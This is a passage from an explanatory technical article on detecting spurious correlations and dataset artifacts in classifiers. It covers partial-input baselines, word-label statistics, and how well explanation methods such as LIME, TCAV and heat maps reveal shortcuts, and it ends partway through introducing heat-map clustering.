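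Time of day is partly a real signal, since kidney function varies over the day. But in a preliminary test, a version of the network trained without time stamps did just as well on held-out data.

Because the seed matters, test results for one trained classifier may not apply to the next, even if the developer uses the same program and data. Variation between seeds also makes comparisons between models less reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons in medical imaging and found that this variation increases the evidence needed to show that one model is better than another.

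### When better scores go with worse results

Models with higher held-out accuracy sometimes do worse on data from elsewhere. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in several real datasets. In such cases, a developer who selects models by held-out accuracy will miss the ones that work best elsewhere. In many benchmarks, though, the two accuracies rise together, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon.

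In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that averaging accuracy over a whole test set can hide the same problem. They trained 1,800 classifiers to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the classifiers, held-out and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the external images that made this correlation as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, or 77 percent of the total, where it was −0.60. Classifiers with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate on this subset, but the remaining images made the overall correlation positive.

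A similar reversal occurred in wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 photographs from a new location, but −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest looked more like the training data, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight.

A search for images with a negative correlation tends to find some by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of classifiers and measured the correlation on another. Random selections gave a strong positive correlation, and the images that classifiers most often got wrong gave a weak one. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the negative correlation, but differences in labelling might partly explain it. If the fifth collection used different criteria for an abnormality, classifiers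 that had best learned the criteria of the other four might disagree with its labels most often.

The affected group also varied widely in size between datasets. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it made up only 6 percent of the external images. And the search requires labelled images from another source, which a developer with only a held-out test set does not have.

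## Can the dataset be tested before any model is trusted?

A developer with only one dataset can still test it before training the classifier they want to use. They can strip every example of the information the task requires and see whether a throwaway classifier can still predict the labels. They can also count how often each recorded feature occurs with each label.

### Training on inputs that should not be enough

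Researchers call the throwaway classifier a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch on the cut training set, and measure its accuracy on the cut test set. Maguolo and Nanni did this when they trained a network on X-rays with the lungs blacked out.

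*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for sentence pairs at about the same time as Gururangan and colleagues. For each of ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues trained a network on only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis), without the first (the premise). On six datasets, the network clearly beat always choosing the most common label. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

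| Collection | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | Someone added or removed an adjective | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

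The last column matters as much as the one before it. On ADD-1, the network had only learned to give every pair the same answer, yet its score of 85.3 percent would look alarming next to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

The gains were largest where workers had written the hypotheses. But on SPR, whose hypotheses came from templates, the network beat the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6 percent). One SPR hypothesis is that a judge was aware of a dismissal. People are usually aware of what they do and objects never are, so part of the network's score may come from knowledge of the world rather than from how the data were made. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be justifiable, but their test can't separate it from artifacts.

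Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to separate the two for questions about images and videos. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text of four parts without the images or videos, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every part. They compared these scores with the same model's score before this training, which reflects only what it already knew.

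On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. The model could learn, for instance, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, which draws on specialist knowledge, GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Training made almost no difference there, so GPT-4o's correct answers probably came mostly from general knowledge.

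A low score without this training is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that without the images, models fell to 25 percent on its multiple-choice questions about medical scans, the score expected from guessing, and concludes that the questions require the images. But before this training, Brown and colleagues' model also scored about 25 percent on both the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

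### Covering the lungs and the optic disc

For medical images, the part to remove is usually the organ that doctors examine. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks to detect five conditions. They trained some networks on the full images, some on images with the lungs covered, and some on images showing only the lungs.

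With a rectangle covering both lungs, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks did better on all five conditions even with the lungs covered, so the rest of the image was more informative than those three facts.

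A radiology resident looked at a sample of the images without lungs and found two of the 35 cases of the conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs were covered. So the networks probably relied on features that doctors don't use. The baseline doesn't identify those features, but they could include pacemakers or traces of the equipment.

The networks trained on full X-rays also did better when tested on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. This seems to be direct evidence that they relied on the wrong region, but it could also have happened because the cut images were so unlike the training images. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that a model trained on whole inputs may behave oddly on cut ones because it has never processed anything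 like them, and a lung-shaped cutout on a black background looks very different from an ordinary X-ray. Training a new model on the cut images avoids this problem, but the results are then evidence about the data, not about the original model.

Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the width of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the width of the hollow in its centre. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 with the full image, and 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc covered, depending on the shape of the cover. One would expect these scores from networks that had learned the right feature.

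However, disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, and the networks seemed to use it. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The enlarged area also included a ring of tissue that these networks had never been trained on, so they may have responded to the ring instead of the size. Either way, covering the disc could not have exposed a shortcut based on its size, because this removes both the shortcut and the real signs of disease.

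### Detecting fake news without reading it

The part that a baseline keeps doesn't have to come from the main input. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines ISOT, a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. Models often score above 0.98 on it in both accuracy and F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. Judging whether an article is true usually takes outside evidence, which these models don't have.

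Verma trained a classifier on the subject label alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. Every real article has the subject label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake ones have six other labels. The two classes came from different publishers, so this is an extreme case of the problem with drawing classes from different sources.

The text alone can also reveal the label, because the name of the news agency Reuters appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. After light cleaning, 19 percent of the articles in a random test set also appeared word for word in the training set. But when Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

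Verma then tested how easily a simple word-based classifier could learn what remained. Trained on 543 articles, 2 percent of the training set, it reached 0.933. Trained on the full set without its 1,000 most influential words, it still reached 0.926. Deleting words can't remove a difference in style that runs through the whole text. Many of the deleted words reflect publishing habits, such as "said" and weekday names in the agency's reports, and "video" and "getty" (from picture credits) in the fake articles.

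A good score from a few hundred examples is suspicious here because checking facts should be hard. It wouldn't be suspicious for a task like telling English from French, which a classifier could learn just as quickly. Verma also tested models trained on ISOT on LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by journalists. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model was as accurate as always answering "real". LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so the change of format probably explains part of the failure.

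### What a baseline's result does not prove

A baseline that does no better than chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a modified version of SNLI, in which they add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The two words together give away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
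|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a model that reads only one sentence of a pair gains nothing from the code. A model that reads both can use the code to label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

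Real datasets aren't built like this, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern in the original SNLI. A version of BERT that read only the hypothesis got 70.1 percent right. When they added the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6 percent right, making 15 percent fewer errors. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people in the captions tend to smile at cameras.

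Feng and colleagues treat the gain as an artifact because they consider the extra noun useless to a human, but it is sometimes useful. In their other example, the noun is "train", from a caption about a toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The noun is some legitimate evidence for that, so the 15 percent probably overstates the artifact. The constructed dataset is still enough to prove the logical point.

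A successful baseline shows only that a model could do well without the rest of the input. A model that has the rest may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They rewrote only the premise, so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis said that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both versions, so it would get at least one wrong.

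Srikanth and Rudinger tried this on RoBERTa, trained on the full sentence pairs. It averaged about 73 percent on 300 rewritten SNLI examples, so it clearly used the premise. But it had scored 91 percent on the ordinary test set, and it got only 42 percent right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The rewritten examples may be harder for other reasons, but the claim in the paper's title that models "don't" ignore context is too strong. Elazar and colleagues later tested more models on ten datasets and found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs," which fits both results.

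### Counting words against labels

Poliak and colleagues also looked for "give-away" words by calculating the share of examples containing each word that had a particular label. This share is misleading for rare words, because a word that appears only once always has a share of 100 percent for one label. Gardner and colleagues built a test that also accounts for how often a word appears.

In their model of biased writers, described earlier, the favoured one of two labels accompanies a share $1/(2-r)$ of a word's appearances, where $r$ is the chance that a writer rejects an example with the other label. If the writers are unbiased, $r$ is zero and the expected share, $p_0$, is one half. With $n$ appearances, chance alone makes the observed share $\hat{p}$ vary around $p_0$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. The test statistic is the number of standard deviations between the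 two:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose that 52 percent of a word's appearances carry the positive label. With 100 appearances, the standard deviation is 0.05, so $z = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4$. Chance would produce a value at least this high about a third of the time. With 10,000 appearances, the standard deviation is 0.005 and $z$ is 4, which chance would produce about once in 30,000 times. The writers' bias is the same in both cases, with $r$ at about 0.08. Putting the biased share into the formula gives

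$$z \approx \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2-r},$$

so $z$ grows with the square root of the number of appearances, however small the bias.

Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI with a Bonferroni correction and a total false-alarm risk of 1 percent. This puts the threshold at a z-statistic of about 4.96. A word with a 52 percent share would need about 15,400 appearances to reach it, while a word with an 83 percent share would need fewer than 60.

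SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is one third. The test flagged the words that earlier studies had found, such as "nobody", and many more. The words with the strongest evidence for the neutral label were "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often added a purpose to make a sentence neutral. Such common words appear only slightly more often with one label than with the others, and a person reading the sentences would be unlikely to suspect them.

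These slight leanings seem to affect trained models too. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words instead of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The label's predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. Single words are very unlike the examples the model was trained on, so it may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

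The number of flagged words is a poor measure of how biased a dataset is, because it also depends on the dataset's size. When Gardner and colleagues took a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, the test flagged far fewer words, although the same people had written the sentences. To compare two datasets, a developer would have to look at the size of the shares as well as $z$.

### Is every correlated word a fault?

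Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes Gardner and colleagues' standard that no single word should predict the label. The paper's example is the review sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data, even though the two words could have the same $z$.

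Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show how hard it is for a dataset to meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Every sentence in the grammar has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones must contain a negation if neither the verb nor the adjective is to predict the label. People would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Reviewers don't write like that, so even a random sample of real reviews would fail the test.

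The words would still matter in a dataset that met the standard. In the perfectly balanced grammar, no single word predicts the label, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related distinction between features that affect the correct label and features that don't, and argues that the former are more common in language tasks.

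Eisenstein's objection seems right for most practical purposes. The test is best used to list suspect words, and someone who knows the task then has to decide which of them should be able to change the label.

### Features that nobody has named

For images, a statistical test can use only the attributes people have recorded. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) score each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can recover it from the image. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut.

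Drenkow and colleagues tried this on 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled as malignant or benign. The year of the image had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, on scales where 1 is a perfect match. The original height and width of the image had similar scores, even though they had resized all the images. Age had a somewhat lower utility and was hard to detect, while skin colour was easier to detect but had no utility. Even a utility of about 0.05 can affect a model's performance. When they added an artificial mark with about that utility to the training images, then reversed its relationship with the label in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

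Year and image size are worth suspecting because they can indicate the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues also say that their method would automatically find cases like the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but this requires a record of which patients had a drain. The skin-lesion records they used have no entry for rulers or ink marks, so the audit could not score those.

Even a complete list of words can still miss artifacts in text. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, point out that word counts can't reveal abstract patterns, such as a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words. That pattern can involve any words, so no particular word needs to correlate with entailment. In Feng and colleagues' coded dataset, every code word has a $z$ of exactly zero.

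A program could test pairs of words instead. A vocabulary of 28,000 words gives 784 million pairs of one premise word and one hypothesis word, but the corrected threshold for $z$ would rise only from about 5 to 6.7. The bigger problem is that most pairs occur too rarely to test. A search through pairs would also still miss the reuse of premise words in the hypothesis, unless somebody thought to measure the overlap between the two sentences.

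Partial-input baselines don't need a list of features. Sourget and colleagues' networks used something outside the lungs that nobody had named in advance. But someone has to choose which part of the input to remove, and the test can miss an artifact inside that part, like the size of the optic disc. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK uses a language model to suggest features to test, which makes the list longer but still limits the search to patterns the model can describe.

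## Do explanations of single predictions reveal an artifact nobody suspected?

Developers can also use explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an input, or which training examples, contributed most to a trained classifier's individual predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such a method would have exposed the patient ID numbers, because the ID would have appeared among the reasons for a prediction. That seems likely for a table with named columns. For an image, though, the explanation is usually a heat map, and somebody has to work out what the highlighted pixels mean.

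### How LIME works

LIME measures how a classifier's output changes when parts of the input are removed, without using the classifier's internal workings. For a photograph, it first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out a random selection of patches, records the classifier's output for the altered picture, and repeats this with many other selections. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches were visible. Altered pictures closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

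Suppose a photograph has three patches: a husky, some snow and some trees. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is greyed out. The linear model that fits all eight combinations of visible and greyed-out patches is 0.1 + 0.8 × snow, where snow is 1 if visible and 0 if not. The husky and the trees have zero weight, so the explanation highlights only the snow.

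In general, LIME looks for the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the original input and $z$ is an altered copy. The list $z'$ has a 1 for each part that is still present and a 0 for each missing part. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short by limiting how many parts it can use.

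Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour can't be explained this way. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so greying out one patch leaves it in all the others, and no patch stands out. The traces of image size that Saleknia and Sabokrou found in large photograph collections probably pose the same problem. A linear model may also fit poorly when the effect of one part depends on another, although LIME can report how well it fits.

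For text, LIME helped people who had no particular artifact in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers without machine-learning expertise to improve the classifier that relied on "Posting". In each round, the workers saw ten messages, each with up to ten highlighted words, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds and about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers did much better on the external web pages. The workers had never seen those pages, but they knew enough about atheism and Christianity to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with either.

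### Gradients, concepts and training examples

Gradient-based attribution uses a network's internal calculations instead of removing parts of the input. It computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class, and displays the results as a heat map. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added to each. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank, usually black, image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network.

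A concept test measures whether a network is sensitive to something that a user has chosen in advance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced one called TCAV. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures. One of the network's layers turns each picture into a list of numbers, $a(x)$, and a linear classifier learns to separate the lists for the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v$, represents the concept. TCAV then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score $h$ for a class such as "zebra":

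$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures will produce some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its score differs consistently from 0.5.

Training-point ranking orders training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique that estimates, without retraining, how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, define the influence score so that a positive value means that removing the training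 example would make the model less confident in its prediction. If the top-ranked examples for an X-ray all show the same hospital tag, it is reasonable to suspect that the model relies on the tag.

### A test with planted artifacts

Many demonstrations of these methods involved artifacts that the researchers already knew or suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the methods when the user doesn't know the artifact. They used X-rays of children's hands sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they linked one class to a planted signal, either a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

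To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the linked class $j$, then added the signal. The score is the share that the network now assigned to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big).$$

A network counted as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The score directly measures how much a network relies on a signal, but computing it requires adding the signal to images, which only someone who already knows the signal can do.

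Adebayo and colleagues then compared heat maps in three ways, using an index of visual similarity. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives some of the results for the hand X-rays.

| Heat maps compared | Tag, simple gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, simple gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
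| Known signal: the spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: the spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: the spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A high value in the top row is good because it means the map highlights the artifact. Both methods did reasonably well with the tag and badly with the blur. In the other two rows, a high value is bad. For example, on images without the tag, Guided Backpropagation produced such similar maps for the spurious and normal networks that a person would have had little reason for concern.

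The simple gradient's value of 0.37 is harder to interpret. The two maps differ considerably, but a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and two sound networks might also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably detect an unknown signal.

Concept tests had a similar limit. For the hand X-rays, the researchers chose concepts that a radiologist would consider, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Their scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. When the researchers added the artifact itself as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. They also tried a program that divides images into segments and uses those as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

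With training-point ranking, the researchers had to start from a test image that contained the signal. If the network was spurious, the top-ranked training images contained the signal more often. But they were also more likely to belong to the same class as the test image, which people often treat as a sign of a good explanation. Someone who didn't know about the signal might therefore have trusted the spurious network more.

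### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

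| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the spurious classifier with any method. Among those who knew what to look for, only the people using TCAV conclusively rejected it, with a median of 2.

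The explanations helped the uninformed group somewhat. Their median rating of the spurious classifier was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the normal classifier higher than the spurious one. The ranked training examples seem only to have made people more cautious, since both classifiers got a 3. The ratings don't show whether a developer who gave a classifier a 3 would investigate further or release it anyway.

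### Why the image has to contain the artifact

A heat map can highlight only what is in the image. If an X-ray has no tag, the map may look normal even though adding one would change the network's prediction. The developer also has to explain the score for the right class. If the tag is linked to one stage of development, an explanation of the score for another stage may not highlight it.

Developers can easily meet the first condition by accident. Suppose there are five equally common classes and every image in one of them has a tag. Ten random images from the held-out test set will include at least one tag about 89 percent of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). But someone who receives only the finished classifier and tests it on images from another hospital may never see the tag. In that respect, the comparison on images without the signal is a harder test than many developers face.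 Developers whose sample includes the tag would still have to notice it in the heat map and realise that it matters.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues disagree with how the 2022 study measured success. They point out that its measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, so nobody can compare a heat map with a concept test. The measures are also hard to interpret. When they applied the known-signal measure to a simple artificial task, ideal heat maps scored 1.000 and maps of random noise scored 0.965.

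Their alternative replaces the human user with another classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the new classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

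The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the entire image. Every type of explanation scored above 0.5. On one of the two collections, which contains pictures of three-dimensional objects, heat maps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.987 and 1.00. The score was at least 0.984 even for images that lacked the artifact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such heat maps that would have revealed that the networks relied on an artifact.

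This is good evidence that explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people don't see, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use those explanations to find an unknown artifact. The new classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that same artifact. A developer with one suspicious network has no such collection and couldn't build one without knowing the artifact.

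### Conspicuous watermarks

The false alarms in the 2022 study may mean that heat maps highlight a tag because it stands out, not because the network uses it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

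Networks trained on the unevenly marked pictures relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures marked the same way but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the evenly marked pictures had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets.

For five attribution methods, the researchers divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio. Whether the network had been trained on unevenly or evenly distributed watermarks explained only 2 to 3 percent. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

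A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. The researchers repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But for three of the five methods, adding the watermark now tended to lower the importance of that area. These methods evidently depended on the pixel values themselves as well as on what the networks had learned.

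The watermark's importance was slightly but consistently higher when the network relied on it, but the difference is too small to notice in a single heat map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a clearer signal after combining many maps, once about 15 percent of the training images had watermarks.

Clark and colleagues tested only one general type of network and used default settings. They ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, which might have helped to separate the networks. They also did not test LIME, which measures how the output changes when a patch of the image is greyed out. LIME should give little weight to a watermark that the network does not use, although greying out a patch also makes the picture unusual, which may itself affect the output.

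### Why the snow was easier to find

In the 2016 study, nearly all the students named the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but the study had no comparison group. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky-and-wolf test with about 30 people for each kind of explanation and a separate group who saw none. Participants studied a biased classifier's predictions, then guessed its answers for new pictures without seeing explanations.

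By the end, people who had seen heat maps from the Grad-CAM method guessed 84.1 percent of the answers correctly, versus 62.9 percent for those who had seen no explanations. Two of the other five methods also helped significantly. Another group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, made without using the classifier, and got only 61.4 percent right. So Grad-CAM did not help merely by drawing attention to conspicuous areas.

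None of the methods helped people predict how a network would tell two species of fox apart. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where the important pixels are but not what matters about them. A highlight on the snow is easy to interpret because people expect a wolf classifier to use the wolf. A highlight on a fox's ear could mean that the network uses the ear's shape, colour or texture, and the ear is a sensible place to look anyway. A background blur is even harder to interpret because it may not produce a clear highlight.

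The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore fairly consistent. Explanations work best when the artifact is a visible object or area with a familiar name and the viewer has some idea of what would be wrong. The students in 2016 had a hint, because the researchers asked them how the classifier told the animals apart. The uninformed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had no such hint, and they were judging whether to recommend a classifier, not trying to name its shortcut.

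Heat maps can fail to show whether a network relies on a cue, even when the cue is visible and people have a specific hypothesis. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions and showed heat maps to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the correct answer only 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

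Replacing the human viewer with an automatic check has not worked well either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly heat maps concentrated on the chest, which should help to identify a network's errors if they come from relying on other parts of the image. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them there and on collections from California and Vietnam. For one network, fewer than 3 percent of the heat maps for positive findings gave the chest less than its proportional share of importance, even though many of those findings were wrong. With an error detector tuned at the training hospital, adding the heat-map measure to the networks' own confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. When they retuned the detector with labelled images from each new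 hospital, the measure improved detection of missed findings in some cases, by up to 0.052, but still did not help with false positives. The study tested for wrong predictions, not artifacts, but its result also makes the check unpromising for finding shortcuts, because a network that relied on a chest drain would produce a heat map centred on the chest.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tries to find artifacts without requiring anyone to name a concept beforehand. It automatically breaks a network's internal activity into components, then calculates how each would change if the network corrected its mistakes. Components linked to an artifact tend to become more active when the network corrects missed cases and less active when it corrects false positives. Components linked to real features of the class change more evenly. The method needs examples of such mistakes, which will be scarce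 if the artifact nearly always matches the label in the held-out data.

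## Can grouping many examples bring an unknown artifact to light?

Several methods sort a large number of examples into groups by what a classifier does with them, so that a person can look at each group as a whole. This helps because a highlighted corner is easy to dismiss in one heat map but needs an explanation when it appears in eighty.

Grouping helps most with fairly rare artifacts. Suppose a hospital's stamp appears on 2 percent of the images in a class. Somebody who picks images at random has to look at about 150 for a 95 percent chance of seeing the stamp even once, and might then dismiss it. If a program places all the stamped images side by side, the stamp is easy to notice.

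### Clustering heat maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts images by their heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They make the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a class back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

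$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$'s activity. If a unit has a share of 6 and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, the earlier units receive 4 and 2. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

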